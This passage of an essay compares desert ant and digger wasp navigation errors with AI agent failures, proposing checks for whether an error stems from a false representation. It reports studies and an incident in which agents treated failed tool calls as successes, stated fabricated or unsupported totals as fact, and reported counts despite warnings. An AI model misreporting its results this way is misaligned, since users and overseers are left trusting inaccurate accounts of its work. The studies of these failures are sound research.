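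The distances the ants ran raise a similar problem. The ants that Collett and colleagues released had walked 15 metres to the feeder but ran only about 11 before they searched. Sommer and Wehner (2003), in *The ant's estimation of distance travelled*, found that ants tend to underestimate how far they have walked, and that the error grows with distance. But a short run need not mean a false estimate. Schwarz, Wystrach and Cheng (2017), in *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience*, report that displaced ants run off all or only part of the home vector, depending on the species and the conditions. The Australian desert ant *Melophorus bagoti* runs off less of it the more the release site differs from the area around its nest. An ant may therefore have an accurate record of the distance but stop following it early in a strange place, and the length of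 the run alone can't distinguish this from an underestimate.

### The wasp at her burrow

Philosophers' favourite example of the opposite case, in which behaviour that looks intelligent turns out to be a fixed routine, is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how the example became famous. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to the entrance of her burrow. She leaves it there, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge reported that someone had once repeated this forty times, always with the same result. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter spread the story, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour.

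In Wooldridge's account, the wasp keeps making an unnecessary visit to the burrow, however many times she has already looked inside. This repetition alone doesn't show that she represents the burrow as unchecked each time. A simple rule, to go in whenever the cricket is at the entrance, explains the forty visits just as well, and it doesn't require anything in the wasp to represent the state of the burrow. If she does represent it as unchecked, it's odd that looking inside never changes that representation.

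The story is also a poor summary of the evidence. The French naturalist Henri Fabre first described the forty repeats in 1879. He also tested a second colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts, and a third, which behaved like the first. He treated the flexible wasps as exceptions, which suited his view that instinct is fixed. Around 1900, the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the test on a related wasp, which stopped making the extra visit after four to seven rounds. Later researchers found from three or four repeats to about twenty, depending on the species.

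Jane Brockmann's 1985 test is the most thorough that Keijzer describes. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 positions around the burrow in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke off the routine and pulled the prey in, five stopped looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Even the repeated visits may not be mistakes. Walter Teschner had noticed that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round underground so they can grip their prey from the front. Brockmann thought the repetition was probably useful because prey can easily get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards.

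Another digger wasp does seem to keep a record that could be wrong. *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once and visits a nest without bringing food before deciding how many caterpillars it needs. Gerard Baerends and his wife replaced natural nests with plaster ones so that they could count the caterpillars and change their number. They found that the wasp adjusted her deliveries to what she had seen on the inspection, and that the effect lasted through that day and even the next. A memory that lasts that long can go out of date. The same animal can therefore follow a fixed routine at the entrance of one burrow while remembering the contents of several others.

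Desert ants do not correct their mistakes completely either. Wehner and colleagues repeated the sideways move with the same ants, some of them more than 50 times in a day. Over the first few runs the ants' course shifted towards the real nest by an average of 9.6 degrees and then stopped shifting, although the nest lay about 56 degrees from their original direction. On the eighteenth run they still covered 37.2 metres on average to reach a nest 9 metres away.

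The ants did learn something, though. After a single move they already searched more on the side where the nest was, which made the trip much shorter, and one undisturbed walk home from the feeder shifted their next course back towards the original direction. Wehner and colleagues explain that an ant cannot learn two routes that don't match, however often it experiences them, because it remembers the way home only as the reverse of the way out. Unlike the wasps in Wooldridge's version, which learn nothing from forty visits, the ants learn from a single trip, but only what this form of memory can hold.

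### Surprise and correction

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the most demanding answer to why it matters whether a creature can correct an error. In his 1982 essay "Rational Animals", he argued that to have a belief, a creature must understand that beliefs can be false, so it needs the concept of error. He discussed an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up at the oak. Malcolm found it natural to say that the dog believed the cat was in the oak, but Davidson disagreed.

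Davidson's evidence for this was surprise. A man thinks he has a coin in his pocket, turns the pocket out and finds nothing. Davidson held that to be surprised, the man must notice the contrast between what he believed and how things are, which requires a belief about his earlier belief. Merely ceasing to believe in the coin isn't enough. Davidson thought that creatures must talk with others to acquire the idea that the world may differ from what they think. On this view, a dog that finds no cat may bark somewhere else, but it never discovers that it was wrong.

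Many critics reply that an animal can be surprised without thinking about its expectations. It only has to expect one thing, perceive another and react to the mismatch. Young children are also a problem for Davidson's view. In the standard test, a child is asked where a puppet will look for a sweet that was moved while the puppet was away, and most children fail until about the age of four. Few parents would conclude that a two-year-old has no beliefs about where the sweets are. If those parents are right, a creature can have beliefs before it understands that a belief can be false.

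Colin Allen, a philosopher who works on animal minds, asks for less. He and the biologist Marc Hauser had considered what the term "concept" should mean in the study of animals and which behaviour would justify crediting animals with concepts (Allen and Hauser, 1991). In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), he set out a three-part test. It is reasonable to say that an animal has a concept of trees, for example, if it can systematically tell some trees from other things, can detect some of its own errors in doing so, and gets better at telling them apart as a result. None of this requires language. Allen argues that only an internal representation could explain the ability to detect such errors, because the animal must compare how it classified the thing with what the thing turned out to be. He offers the test as good grounds for crediting an animal with a concept, not as a strict definition.

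The middle part is hard to observe. Young vervet monkeys sometimes give the eagle alarm call when they see harmless birds, and adults do this less often. The young monkeys may have noticed their mistakes, or they may simply have stopped making calls that brought no response. In *Animal Metacognition*, a review of research on whether animals monitor their own uncertainty, Smith, Beran and colleagues acknowledge that in some experiments simple associative learning could make animals appear to do so.

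According to Wehner and colleagues, a desert ant adjusts its home vector whenever it arrives at a familiar place and the current state of its path integration does not match the stored one. On this account, the ant detects an error and does better next time. It seems to pass Allen's test for the location of its nest, though most people would hesitate to say it has the concept of a nest. The test can therefore hardly be one for belief, but it may still be a good one for representation, because whatever the mismatch changes in the ant changes in response to a fact about the nest, and a limp or a stuck joint does not respond to such facts.

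### Four checks

The ant and wasp cases suggest four checks for any error that might come from a false representation. The pattern check tests whether the errors occur where one particular false content would produce them. The dependence check tests whether the errors change when someone changes the source of that content. The correction check tests whether evidence against the content stops the errors. The spread check tests whether the same content explains different kinds of action.

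The pattern check mainly rules out chance. Take an agent that looks for a file in a project with 20 folders, none of which contains it any more. An old note in its context gives one of the folders as the file's location. The agent makes ten searches, and eight of them go to that folder. If it had chosen at random each time, the probability of at least eight would be

P(8 or more) = Σₖ C(10, k) × (1/20)ᵏ × (19/20)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 8, 9 and 10,

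which comes to about 1.6 in a billion. (One has to name the folder in advance. The probability that some folder or other gets eight searches is twenty times higher, though still tiny.)

So the agent was not choosing at random, but that does not mean it took the file to be there. It might have a habit of starting with that folder because projects of this kind usually keep such files there. Suppose an agent guided by the old note would pick the folder 80 per cent of the time. The probability of exactly eight out of ten would then be about 0.3, nearly 200 million times higher than under random choice. But the probability would also be about 0.3 for an agent that picked the folder 80 per cent of the time out of habit, so the ratio from the previous section is one for these two explanations.

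### Bias, variance and an old stock count

Numerical answers allow a finer version of the pattern check. Statisticians split the average squared error of a set of answers into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The bias is the distance between the average answer and the truth, and the variance measures how far the answers scatter around their average. Suppose a shop has 40 lamps in stock, but the agent's context contains an old reading of 55. Asked five times in separate runs, the agent answers 55, 55, 54, 56 and 55. The average is 55, so the squared bias is 15² = 225, and the variance is 0.4. Another agent answers 10, 70, 40, 25 and 55. Its average is 40, so it has no bias, but its variance is 450. The second agent's errors are larger on average, but they give no evidence that it relied on the old reading.

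Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this split to language models. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. Their measure, which they call error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error,

where the sums run over all the questions in a test. It is close to 0 for the first agent above (0.4 out of 225.4) and exactly 1 for the second. The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question from the same model. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the split that compares probabilities instead of numbers, and for programming tasks they recorded which of the automatic tests the model's code passed.

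The main result was that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for difficult science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain the result. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question, or the attempts at each programming task, into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate. Model size had mixed effects. In one family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

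If long tasks mostly produce scattered errors, many of agents' failures on them won't pass the pattern check. But high bias doesn't establish a false representation. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The agent in the lamp example has no wrong goal. It may be trying to report the stock correctly from an old figure, and its measured bias would be the same.

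Errors from a false content can also show up as variance. If the agent relies on the old reading in half of its runs and checks the shelf in the other half, it will answer 55 and 40 equally often. The squared bias and the variance are then both 56.25, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.5, even though every wrong answer comes from the same old reading. If the old reading differs between runs, say 55 in half of them and 25 in the rest, an agent that always repeats it has an average answer of 40 and an error-incoherence of 1, so it looks completely erratic by this measure. Anyone looking for false content should therefore compare each answer with what the agent had read in that run, and not only with the average.

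### Changing the source

A third agent has seen the current stock of 40 but always adds 15, perhaps because it counts the lamps in the shop window twice. It also answers 55, or close to it, every time, so the answers alone don't distinguish it from the agent that relies on the old reading.

The dependence check separates them. Change the old reading from 55 to 20, leave the 40 lamps on the shelf, and ask again. The agent that trusts the old reading now answers 20, while the one that adds 15 still answers 55. If *r* is the old reading and *s* the true stock, one can write the average answer as

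answer = s + w(r − s) + c,

where *w* is the weight the agent gives to the old reading and *c* is a fixed habit. With a reading of 55, both an agent with *w* = 1 and *c* = 0 and one with *w* = 0 and *c* = 15 give 55. So does a mixture with *w* = 0.5 and *c* = 7.5. When the reading falls by 35, the answer falls by 35*w*, which is 35 for the first agent, nothing for the second and 17.5 for the mixture. The squared bias of the agent that trusts the reading actually goes up, from 225 to 400. Its errors have got worse, and that is good evidence about where they come from.

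The researchers who put ants on stilts did the same thing when they altered the ants' strides and left the nest and feeder alone. Another way is to compare ants with different home vectors at the same place. For *The Guidance of Desert Ants by Extended Landmarks* (2001), the team that had trained ants in the 15-metre channel caught some ants at the feeder and others close to the nest on their way back, and released both groups at the same sites. An ant from the feeder still has its whole home vector, while an ant from near the nest has used up almost all of it. If the two groups behave differently in the same surroundings, the difference must come from something they brought with them.

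### Correction and spread

For the correction check, the experimenter leaves the source alone and gives the agent evidence that its content is false. An agent that answered 55 because of the old reading should answer 40 once it has read a fresh count. The agent that adds 15 already had the correct count, so it will still answer 55. The experimenter also needs a comparison message of the same length, such as one about the shop's opening hours, because any new text might change what a model does next. If that message also makes the error disappear, the evidence did not cause the correction. A restart is a poor test because it can clear a stuck program as well as an old reading.

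If an error persists despite the evidence, it is more likely to come from a fixed routine, but this isn't proof. The wasps that went on visiting their burrows may have had no false representation, but the ants that ran to the wrong spot for the fiftieth time probably still had one, and people also keep some false beliefs despite good evidence. We learn more from the check when the evidence corrects the error, provided that the other kind of message had no effect.

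The spread check asks whether one false content explains actions that would otherwise need separate explanations. Collett and colleagues found such a case in ants they trained on a one-way circuit. The ants walked northeast through a channel to a feeder, and the researchers then carried them south to the start of a second channel, which led northwest back to the nest. After several days of this, ants released from the feeder onto open ground ran home almost due west, between southwest, the reverse of their outward route, and northwest, the direction of the return channel. This error alone might be specific to the journey home, but ants leaving the nest without the channels also went wrong, running almost due east towards a place where they had never found food. The researchers propose that the ant stores one position for the feeder and uses it in both directions, so an adjustment made because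 of the journey home also shifts the journey out.

In the shop, an agent that takes the stock to be 55 should act on that number as well as answer "55". If it is instructed to reorder when there are fewer than 50 lamps, it should not reorder, and it should accept an order for 50 lamps that the shop cannot fill. Copying a number from the context would explain the answer but not these decisions. Three unrelated habits could also produce this behavior, but that is hard to believe if, after the old reading is changed to 20, the agent answers "20", reorders, and turns down an order for 30 lamps that are on the shelf.

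The ants' actions cover a narrow range by comparison, since both are walks between the nest and one feeder. A belief would have to guide a much wider range of actions.

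## Failed tool calls treated as successes

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at a cybersecurity firm, tried out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent for working with files and code. He asked it to rename the folder it was running in and move its files into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". By the end of the session, Gupta could not find the new folder, and the agent had told him that the old one was empty and his data was lost.

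WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells the session from Gupta's account. The agent pointed out that it could not rename a folder while running inside it, and proposed to create a new folder and move the files there instead. According to Gupta, the mkdir command to create the folder failed, but the agent still moved the files to the folder that did not exist. When Gupta asked it to undo this, it tried to get the files back from the missing folder, failed, and confessed to "gross incompetence". Slashdot quotes its explanation that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently".

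According to Gupta, the files were lost because Windows renames a file when told to move it to a folder that doesn't exist. If the old folder held three files, the first move would rename the first file "anuraag_xyz project". The second move would give the second file the same name, overwriting the first, and the third would overwrite the second, leaving only the third file.

Gupta also posted his account on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. In the copy of the thread on the site frontpage, a commenter says that the agent's first command moved only loose files, leaving the subfolders behind, and that the agent then tried to move the subfolders separately. The news reports don't mention this step. A single misrepresentation, that the new folder exists, would explain all of these actions, but each of them also has another possible explanation.

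| What the agent did | Explanation if it took the folder to exist | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the files to the new folder | The folder was ready for them | This was the next step of its plan |
| Moved the subfolders separately | The first command had missed them | They still appeared in the old folder |
| Looked for the files in the new folder | The files should have been there | The record named no other place |
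| Said that creating the folder had probably failed | The failed searches contradicted what it had assumed | Gupta had complained, and it looked for a fault in the record |

### What may have happened to the files

Gupta's technical explanation may be wrong. He wrote that he knew almost nothing about how Windows commands work and that an AI had helped him with the analysis. The agent had used one command with an asterisk to move everything. One commenter wrote that Windows refuses such a command when the destination is not a folder, while another claimed that Windows creates the missing folder. Someone else noticed that Gupta's explanation would leave a file named after the project on his desktop, and that the agent's command output showed no such file.

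Other commenters suspected that the harness was at fault. Gemini CLI keeps the agent inside its project folder, and the new folder was meant to be outside it, which could explain why mkdir failed. One guessed that the harness had deleted the files because it could not move them out.

None of these suggestions explains everything. If Windows had refused the move, the files would have stayed where they were, but the agent described the old folder as empty. If Windows had created the folder, Gupta should have found it. The commenter who favoured that explanation thought the agent had later looked for the folder in the wrong place. If so, the agent misrepresented where the folder was, not whether it existed. Gupta filed a bug report with a transcript of the session. In the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, the editor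 calls this a "purported" record and writes only that the agent "allegedly proceeded as if the directory existed".

What mkdir returned matters more to the question of misrepresentation than how the files disappeared. If it returned a success message, the agent relied on a false report. If it returned nothing, or an error that the agent did not act on, the agent expected success and did not check. The model's confession can't settle which of these happened. The model wrote it after Gupta complained, from the same record that Gupta could see, and the word "likely" suggests it was guessing about what had gone wrong. The confession is therefore weak evidence of the state that guided the model's earlier actions.

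A single session provides only limited evidence on the four checks from the ant experiments. The pattern fits the false content, but an agent that was only working through its plan would have made the same moves. The search for the files is better evidence, because it was not part of the plan. There is no dependence check, because nobody repeated the session with a working mkdir or with an error message that the agent could hardly miss. The agent changed its account after its searches failed, but Gupta's complaint alone might have prompted the change. Researchers have since produced such failures on purpose.

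### How often agents notice a fault

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials in which six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families acted as agents on 24 tasks with simulated tools, including a file system and a travel-booking service. In some trials, the agent received an error message because one tool call timed out, named a tool that had just disappeared, or used a parameter that the tool no longer recognised. In others, the call worked, but Kraishan's software altered the result before the agent saw it, for instance by changing a number by 20 to 60 per cent or dropping an item from a list. A separate model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, then used the agent's next words to classify whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

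Agents did so in 91.3 per cent of trials with an error message and in 58.8 per cent of trials with an altered value. They also did so in 26.8 per cent of trials in which the call had succeeded and nothing was wrong. Some of the apparent successes with altered values must therefore be false alarms that happened to coincide with a fault. Suppose that agents notice a share *n* of the faults, and that they raise a false alarm at the usual rate *f* in the rest. The share of trials in which they report a problem is then

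d = n + (1 − n) × f, so n = (d − f) / (1 − f).

With *f* = 0.268, this gives *n* = 0.88 for faults with an error message and 0.44 for altered values. By this rough estimate, agents missed more than half of the altered values.

The three faults with error messages call for different responses, such as trying again or finding another tool, yet agents noticed all of them at almost exactly the same rate. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message and pay much less attention to the content of a result. However, an agent that noticed something odd but didn't mention it counts as having missed it. The judging model also disagreed with a human in about 14 per cent of the trials that both assessed.

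Kraishan also had each model do the same task twice without any fault. The two runs left the files, bookings and other records in the same final state only 63.3 per cent of the time, and for three of the models only 41.7 per cent. This scatter is the baseline for judging the effect of a fault. After an altered value, the final state matched that of a fault-free run 60.4 per cent of the time, which is within the normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly made a difference, lowering the match rate to 39.9 per cent. Without the repeated fault-free runs, one might have blamed the altered values for the nearly 40 per cent of final states that differed, although almost as many would have differed anyway.

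### Believing a false report

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that had to add up a company's revenue. The tool returned only half the rows and gave no sign that any were missing. The agent correctly added the rows it received, but reported the result as "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was 48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues tested four models (Llama-3.1 in a small and a large version, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) as agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a small local web server. They used nine kinds of fault, and each task had another route to the right answer, such as a second copy of the data. A separate model sorted the final answers of 2,100 runs into correct answers, what the researchers call fabrications (wrong or unsupported answers stated as fact), and honest failures (the agent reported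 that it could not get the data or gave no result). The percentages below are averages over the four models.

| Fault | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 38.3 | 39.5 | 22.2 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 55.6 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 6.6 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | 14.7 | 60.0 | 25.3 |
| Network error | 13.9 | 58.3 | 27.8 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 33.3 | 53.4 |
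| Script ended with an error | 11.1 | 55.6 | 33.3 |
| File or record not found | 11.1 | 58.6 | 30.3 |
| Database locked | 6.1 | 55.3 | 38.6 |

The small Llama answered correctly in 19 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 68 per cent. Fabrication rates ranged from 6 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 to 26 per cent for the small Llama, but truncated data produced the most fabrications in every model. The true effect of truncation is probably larger than the table shows, because truncation changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for instance when the result already had only one row.

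The agent based its answer of 32,000 on a result that was false as a report of the whole table, so "fabrication" is a poor name for the error. A person with the same printout could have made the same mistake. A false representation would produce this kind of error, so it is worth applying the checks to this case.

In another experiment, Kaynar and colleagues kept the fault at the same call and changed only what the agent received. When the agent received misleading partial data, 35.2 per cent of runs ended in a fabrication, compared with 16.0 per cent when it received a message that the data was unavailable. The errors therefore depend on the content of the result, not just on the failure of the call. A stricter test of this dependence would be to give the agent the other half of the revenue table. An agent that relies on the rows it receives should then answer 16,750, which hardly any other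 explanation would predict. Kaynar and colleagues graded answers against the true total, so their results do not show how many of the wrong answers followed the partial data exactly.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) examined 15 public research databases that programs can query directly. Ten of them ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count of all records as if the request had been valid. In the worst case, the count was 691 times too large. The researchers then gave agents the documentation for nine such services, either correct or with one filter's name changed. The agents answered 92.1 per cent of the questions correctly with the correct documentation, but gave a wrong count 89.8 per cent of the time with the changed name.

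The changed name caused these errors, which satisfies the dependence check. Anyone can find out in advance which number to expect by sending the faulty request, which makes a good pattern check possible. But these results don't settle whether the agent takes the returned number to be the count of, for example, human genes, or copies it into its answer without interpreting it.

The spread check could separate these, but the evidence on it is limited. Kraishan's altered values hardly affected the final state of the files and bookings, although agents often repeated them in their reports. This doesn't show that the false values influenced only what the agents wrote, because many of the tasks may never have required an action that depended on the altered value. Testing this would require giving the agent with the 32,000 a second job that depends on that figure, such as ordering new stock only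 if revenue was above 40,000.

In 91 per cent of the runs with truncated or malformed data, agents made the faulty call again at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts the bad data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it. In support, they compare runs by how many times the agent retried a call that had visibly failed. Agents that retried at least three times fabricated an answer in 7.0 per cent of runs, against 20.7 per cent for those that retried once or not at all. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a truncated result never visibly fails, so all the runs with truncated data fall into the group with few retries and raise its rate. When a tool refused access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11 and 15 per cent however often the agent retried.

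It is also unclear how much reasoning protects an agent from this error. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the models from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrications after truncated data rose from 38 to 52 per cent. This suggests that agents sometimes work out that a result is incomplete when they can reason first. But Kraishan compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary models of the same family and found that the reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often. They changed their next action more often, but did not reach the right state more often. They may have used the extra reasoning to plan their next step rather than to examine what they had received. This is only a possibility, because the study compared just three pairs of models, one of which had technical trouble with its tool calls.

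### Expecting success without checking

An agent in a simulated company had to tell colleagues about their invalid passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but the click it requested was malformed and the page did not change. The agent then typed the message for Mark, which contained his password, and sent it to Mike.

The page correctly showed that the conversation with Mike was still open, so no tool had given a false report. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) distinguishes two mistakes in this episode. It attributes the malformed click to a lack of knowledge about how web pages work, and it calls the message a hallucinated action, meaning one based on made-up or misread information about the situation.

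Agents' runs vary so much that a mistake of this kind may not recur when somebody repeats the task. Zhang and colleagues therefore save the agent's whole context just before the critical action and ask various models for only the next action. Another model then judges whether that action is faithful to the instructions, the history and the current page. In the example, a model passes if it tries again to open Mark's conversation, and fails if it goes ahead with the message as though the click had worked. Zhang and colleagues report that even the best models of the time made such mistakes, and that assuming that an earlier action had succeeded was a recurring pattern.

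The message to Mike is just what we would expect if the agent falsely represented Mark's conversation as open. It is also what we would expect if the agent followed a rule of typing the message after clicking on the name, which requires no information about which conversation is open. A digger wasp would be following a similar rule if she entered her burrow whenever the cricket lay at the entrance.

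A saved context makes the dependence check fairly easy. The experimenter can delete the failed click from the history and leave the page as it is. If the model no longer sends the message, its own earlier action caused the error. Next, the experimenter can ask the model to do something else that depends on who will read the text, such as adding a greeting or attaching that person's file. A greeting to Mark would fit the false content, while a greeting to Mike would show that the model had the right information and didn't use it when it wrote the message.

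The correction check gives mixed results. The agent carried on even though the page showed Mike's name. Explicit error messages are much more effective. In Kraishan's trials, agents that received one continued as if nothing was wrong only 4 per cent of the time. Kraishan also tested a general instruction to check after every tool call whether the result was what the agent expected, but it did not help. Two Claude models noticed 60.6 per cent of the altered values without the instruction and 59.6 per cent with it.

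An agent can also skip a check without misrepresenting its environment. Suppose it estimates that mkdir works 99 times out of 100. As with the command that turns off the lights, that estimate can still be right when the command fails. The agent's mistake is to move the files without checking that the folder exists. Listing the contents of a folder takes about a second. If lost files would take their owner ten hours to redo, or 36,000 seconds, the check is worthwhile whenever the probability of failure is above one in 36,000. An agent that skips it may be treating success as certain, or it may never compare the one second with the ten hours, and its actions are the same in both cases.

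### Inventing an answer

Agents sometimes report a result even when the tool has returned a clear error. When Kaynar and colleagues denied an agent permission to read a file, it still fabricated a result in 15.3 per cent of runs. The permission error contained no revenue figure that the agent could have mistaken for the true one.

In the experiment that varied only the content of the result, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 25 per cent of runs with partial data and in none of those with a refusal. For the small Llama, the figures were 37 and 33 per cent. DeepSeek-V4's wrong answers seem to have depended on misleading data, whereas the small Llama gave them almost as often without it. Some of the small Llama's answers after a refusal may still have been based on data, because the experiment also counts an answer as fabricated when the agent finds another copy of the data and then miscalculates.

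The best evidence that inventing an answer differs from believing a false report comes from a test in which agents were given an added instruction to report missing data and never to state a value they had not obtained from a tool. Fabrications fell from 15 to 6 per cent after a denied permission and from 13 to 7 per cent after a demand for a login. They did not fall after truncated data, where the rate was 38 per cent without the instruction and 40 per cent with it. This is what one would expect if the agents with truncated data believed they had the whole table, because they would already have been following the instruction.

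The same result serves as a correction check. The instruction contained no evidence about the company's revenue, so it could not have corrected a false representation of that revenue. An error that goes away after such an instruction probably occurred because the agent was willing to answer without evidence.

The other checks would also help to tell the two apart. Changing the figures in the locked file should not affect an invented total, since the agent has never read them. Invented totals should also usually vary from run to run, but a model might invent the same number every time, so agreement between runs would not prove that the totals came from a false report.

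Spread is a less reliable guide, because an invented number can affect more than the final answer. If the agent writes "revenue was 50,000" halfway through a task, the sentence becomes part of the context, and the agent may later use it to decide what to order. It then has the same effect as a false report from a tool. An experimenter who looks only at the later actions would trace them all to one false claim but might miss that the agent made it up.

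### Reporting a number despite a warning

Dip and colleagues tried to correct agents that had received a false count. They built a catalogue of 400 records and asked the agents how many records matched two or three conditions. In some runs, a fault made the counting service ignore or misread a condition. The service returned only a number, so the agents could not spot the mistake by looking at the records. Seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0 per cent of the runs with a fault.

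The harness can detect many of these faults with two extra requests, one for the number of records that don't match the condition and one for the total without the condition. The matching and non-matching records must add up to that total. Suppose the catalogue contains 120 blood samples and the agent asks how many are human. If the service ignores that condition, it returns 120 for human samples and 120 for non-human samples. These add up to 240 instead of 120, so at least one of the counts must be wrong.

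When the harness passed this on as a warning, the agents still gave a wrong count in 70.1 per cent of runs. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in runs without a fault to 0.43 after a warning, and 40 per cent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so the agents had not simply overlooked it. In tests with an earlier version of the warning, the agents reported the number it was about in 64.4 per cent of cases.

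By the correction check, an error that survives good evidence looks like the work of a fixed routine. The stated confidence points to something else. Suppose an agent gains one point for a right answer, loses *c* points for a wrong one and gets nothing for giving no answer. If *p* is its probability that the number is right, it does best to answer whenever

p − c × (1 − p) > 0.

At *p* = 0.43, this holds as long as *c* is below about 0.75. An agent that has learned that wrong answers are penalized only lightly will therefore give the number even though it considers the number more likely wrong than right. According to research cited by Dip and colleagues, the training and scoring of models do reward guessing in this way.

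They then allowed the agents to answer that the count could not be determined. Together with the warning, this reduced wrong answers to 18.2 per cent. In a separate test, a prompt that encouraged caution but gave no evidence of a fault left 73.3 per cent wrong. The agents needed both evidence of a fault and permission to abstain. Even with both, results varied widely among the seven models. One gave no wrong answers, while another gave 59 per cent.

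Three newer models from OpenAI also responded differently from one another. The warning alone reduced wrong answers from 89.4 to 11.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol but only from 62.3 to 53.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, and wrong answers rose slightly for GPT-5.6 Luna. Sol may have improved partly because it became less likely to give a number on any task. In the same setting, its correct answers on tasks without any fault fell from 98.6 to 77.8 per cent.

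The word "warning" might lower an agent's stated confidence without changing anything that guides its actions. This is less likely, at least for the models that abstained when allowed to, because the information that something was wrong with the number affected what they did once they had an alternative. To use the correction check on an agent's answers, an experimenter therefore has to let the agent say that it doesn't know. Otherwise the agent may report the count whether or not it still takes it to be right.

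## Instruction files that no longer match the code

An instruction file can mislead an agent earlier than a false tool result can, because the harness loads the file at the start of every session, before the agent has taken a step. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, and Codex reads AGENTS.md, which is becoming a shared format across tools, according to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026). A typical file describes where the login code is, how to run the tests and which conventions new code should follow.

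Statements in an instruction file are usually true when somebody writes them. Later changes to the code can make them false, and the automatic tests that soon catch broken code don't detect this. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched the instruction files of 356 public projects for names of functions, files and other pieces of code that existed when the file was first saved but had since disappeared. They found at least one in 23.0 per cent of the projects. This figure is rough, because one author checked 50 of these names by hand and judged only 32 to be out of date, and the search missed any name added in a later edit. Only 1.3 per cent of all the names they could trace had disappeared, so an agent that trusts its instruction file about such names will usually be right.

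Software companies also have outdated instruction files. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* reports that the Codex developers' own AGENTS.md instructed agents for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed. In *Codified Context* (2026), a report on using agents in a large project, outdated documents led agents at least twice to write code that conflicted with recent changes.

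### Three stale lines

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with three outdated lines from the instruction files of real projects. In pyflow, a program that analyses other programs, AGENTS.md gave a command for running a group of tests, but the developers had moved those tests to another folder. In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the line named the file that used to contain a piece of code. In aghub, the instructions for adding a component began in a folder that no longer existed. Since the code moved, the developers had edited these instruction files 2, 13 and 4 times, respectively, without correcting the outdated line.

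The researchers planted 22 small bugs in the three projects and asked agents to fix them. For each bug they prepared three versions of the instruction file, one with the stale line, one with the line corrected and one without it. The code and the bug report stayed the same. Two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, worked on each bug in Claude Code five or seven times with each version, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent executed, read or wrote something at the old path.

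| Line in the instruction file | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run with each of the three instruction files, so anyone who checked only the finished work would have found no difference in the files' effects.

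The zeros for cog do not show that the agents rejected the stale line. The planted bugs were close to the file it named, but no repair required that file, and the agents found the right file within two calls. An agent that believed the code was still at its old location would therefore have behaved the same as one that ignored the line.

### A test run without tests

In one of the pyflow runs, Sonnet had to find a condition that the researchers had reversed. It searched the code, read the right file and corrected the condition, as it did in the matching runs with the other two versions of the instruction file. To check the repair, it then ran the command from AGENTS.md, which starts pytest on the folder "tests/ifds". The developers had moved that folder to "tests/analysis/ifds", so pytest found nothing to test and ended with an error.

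But the agent had shortened the output by passing it through tail, a program that prints only the last lines of a text. When programs are linked this way, the shell by default reports only whether the last one succeeded. Tail had succeeded, so the shell reported success. The printed text still showed that no tests had run, and the agent made two more attempts before it had properly tested the repair. It needed one call to do this with the corrected line, and two with no line at all.

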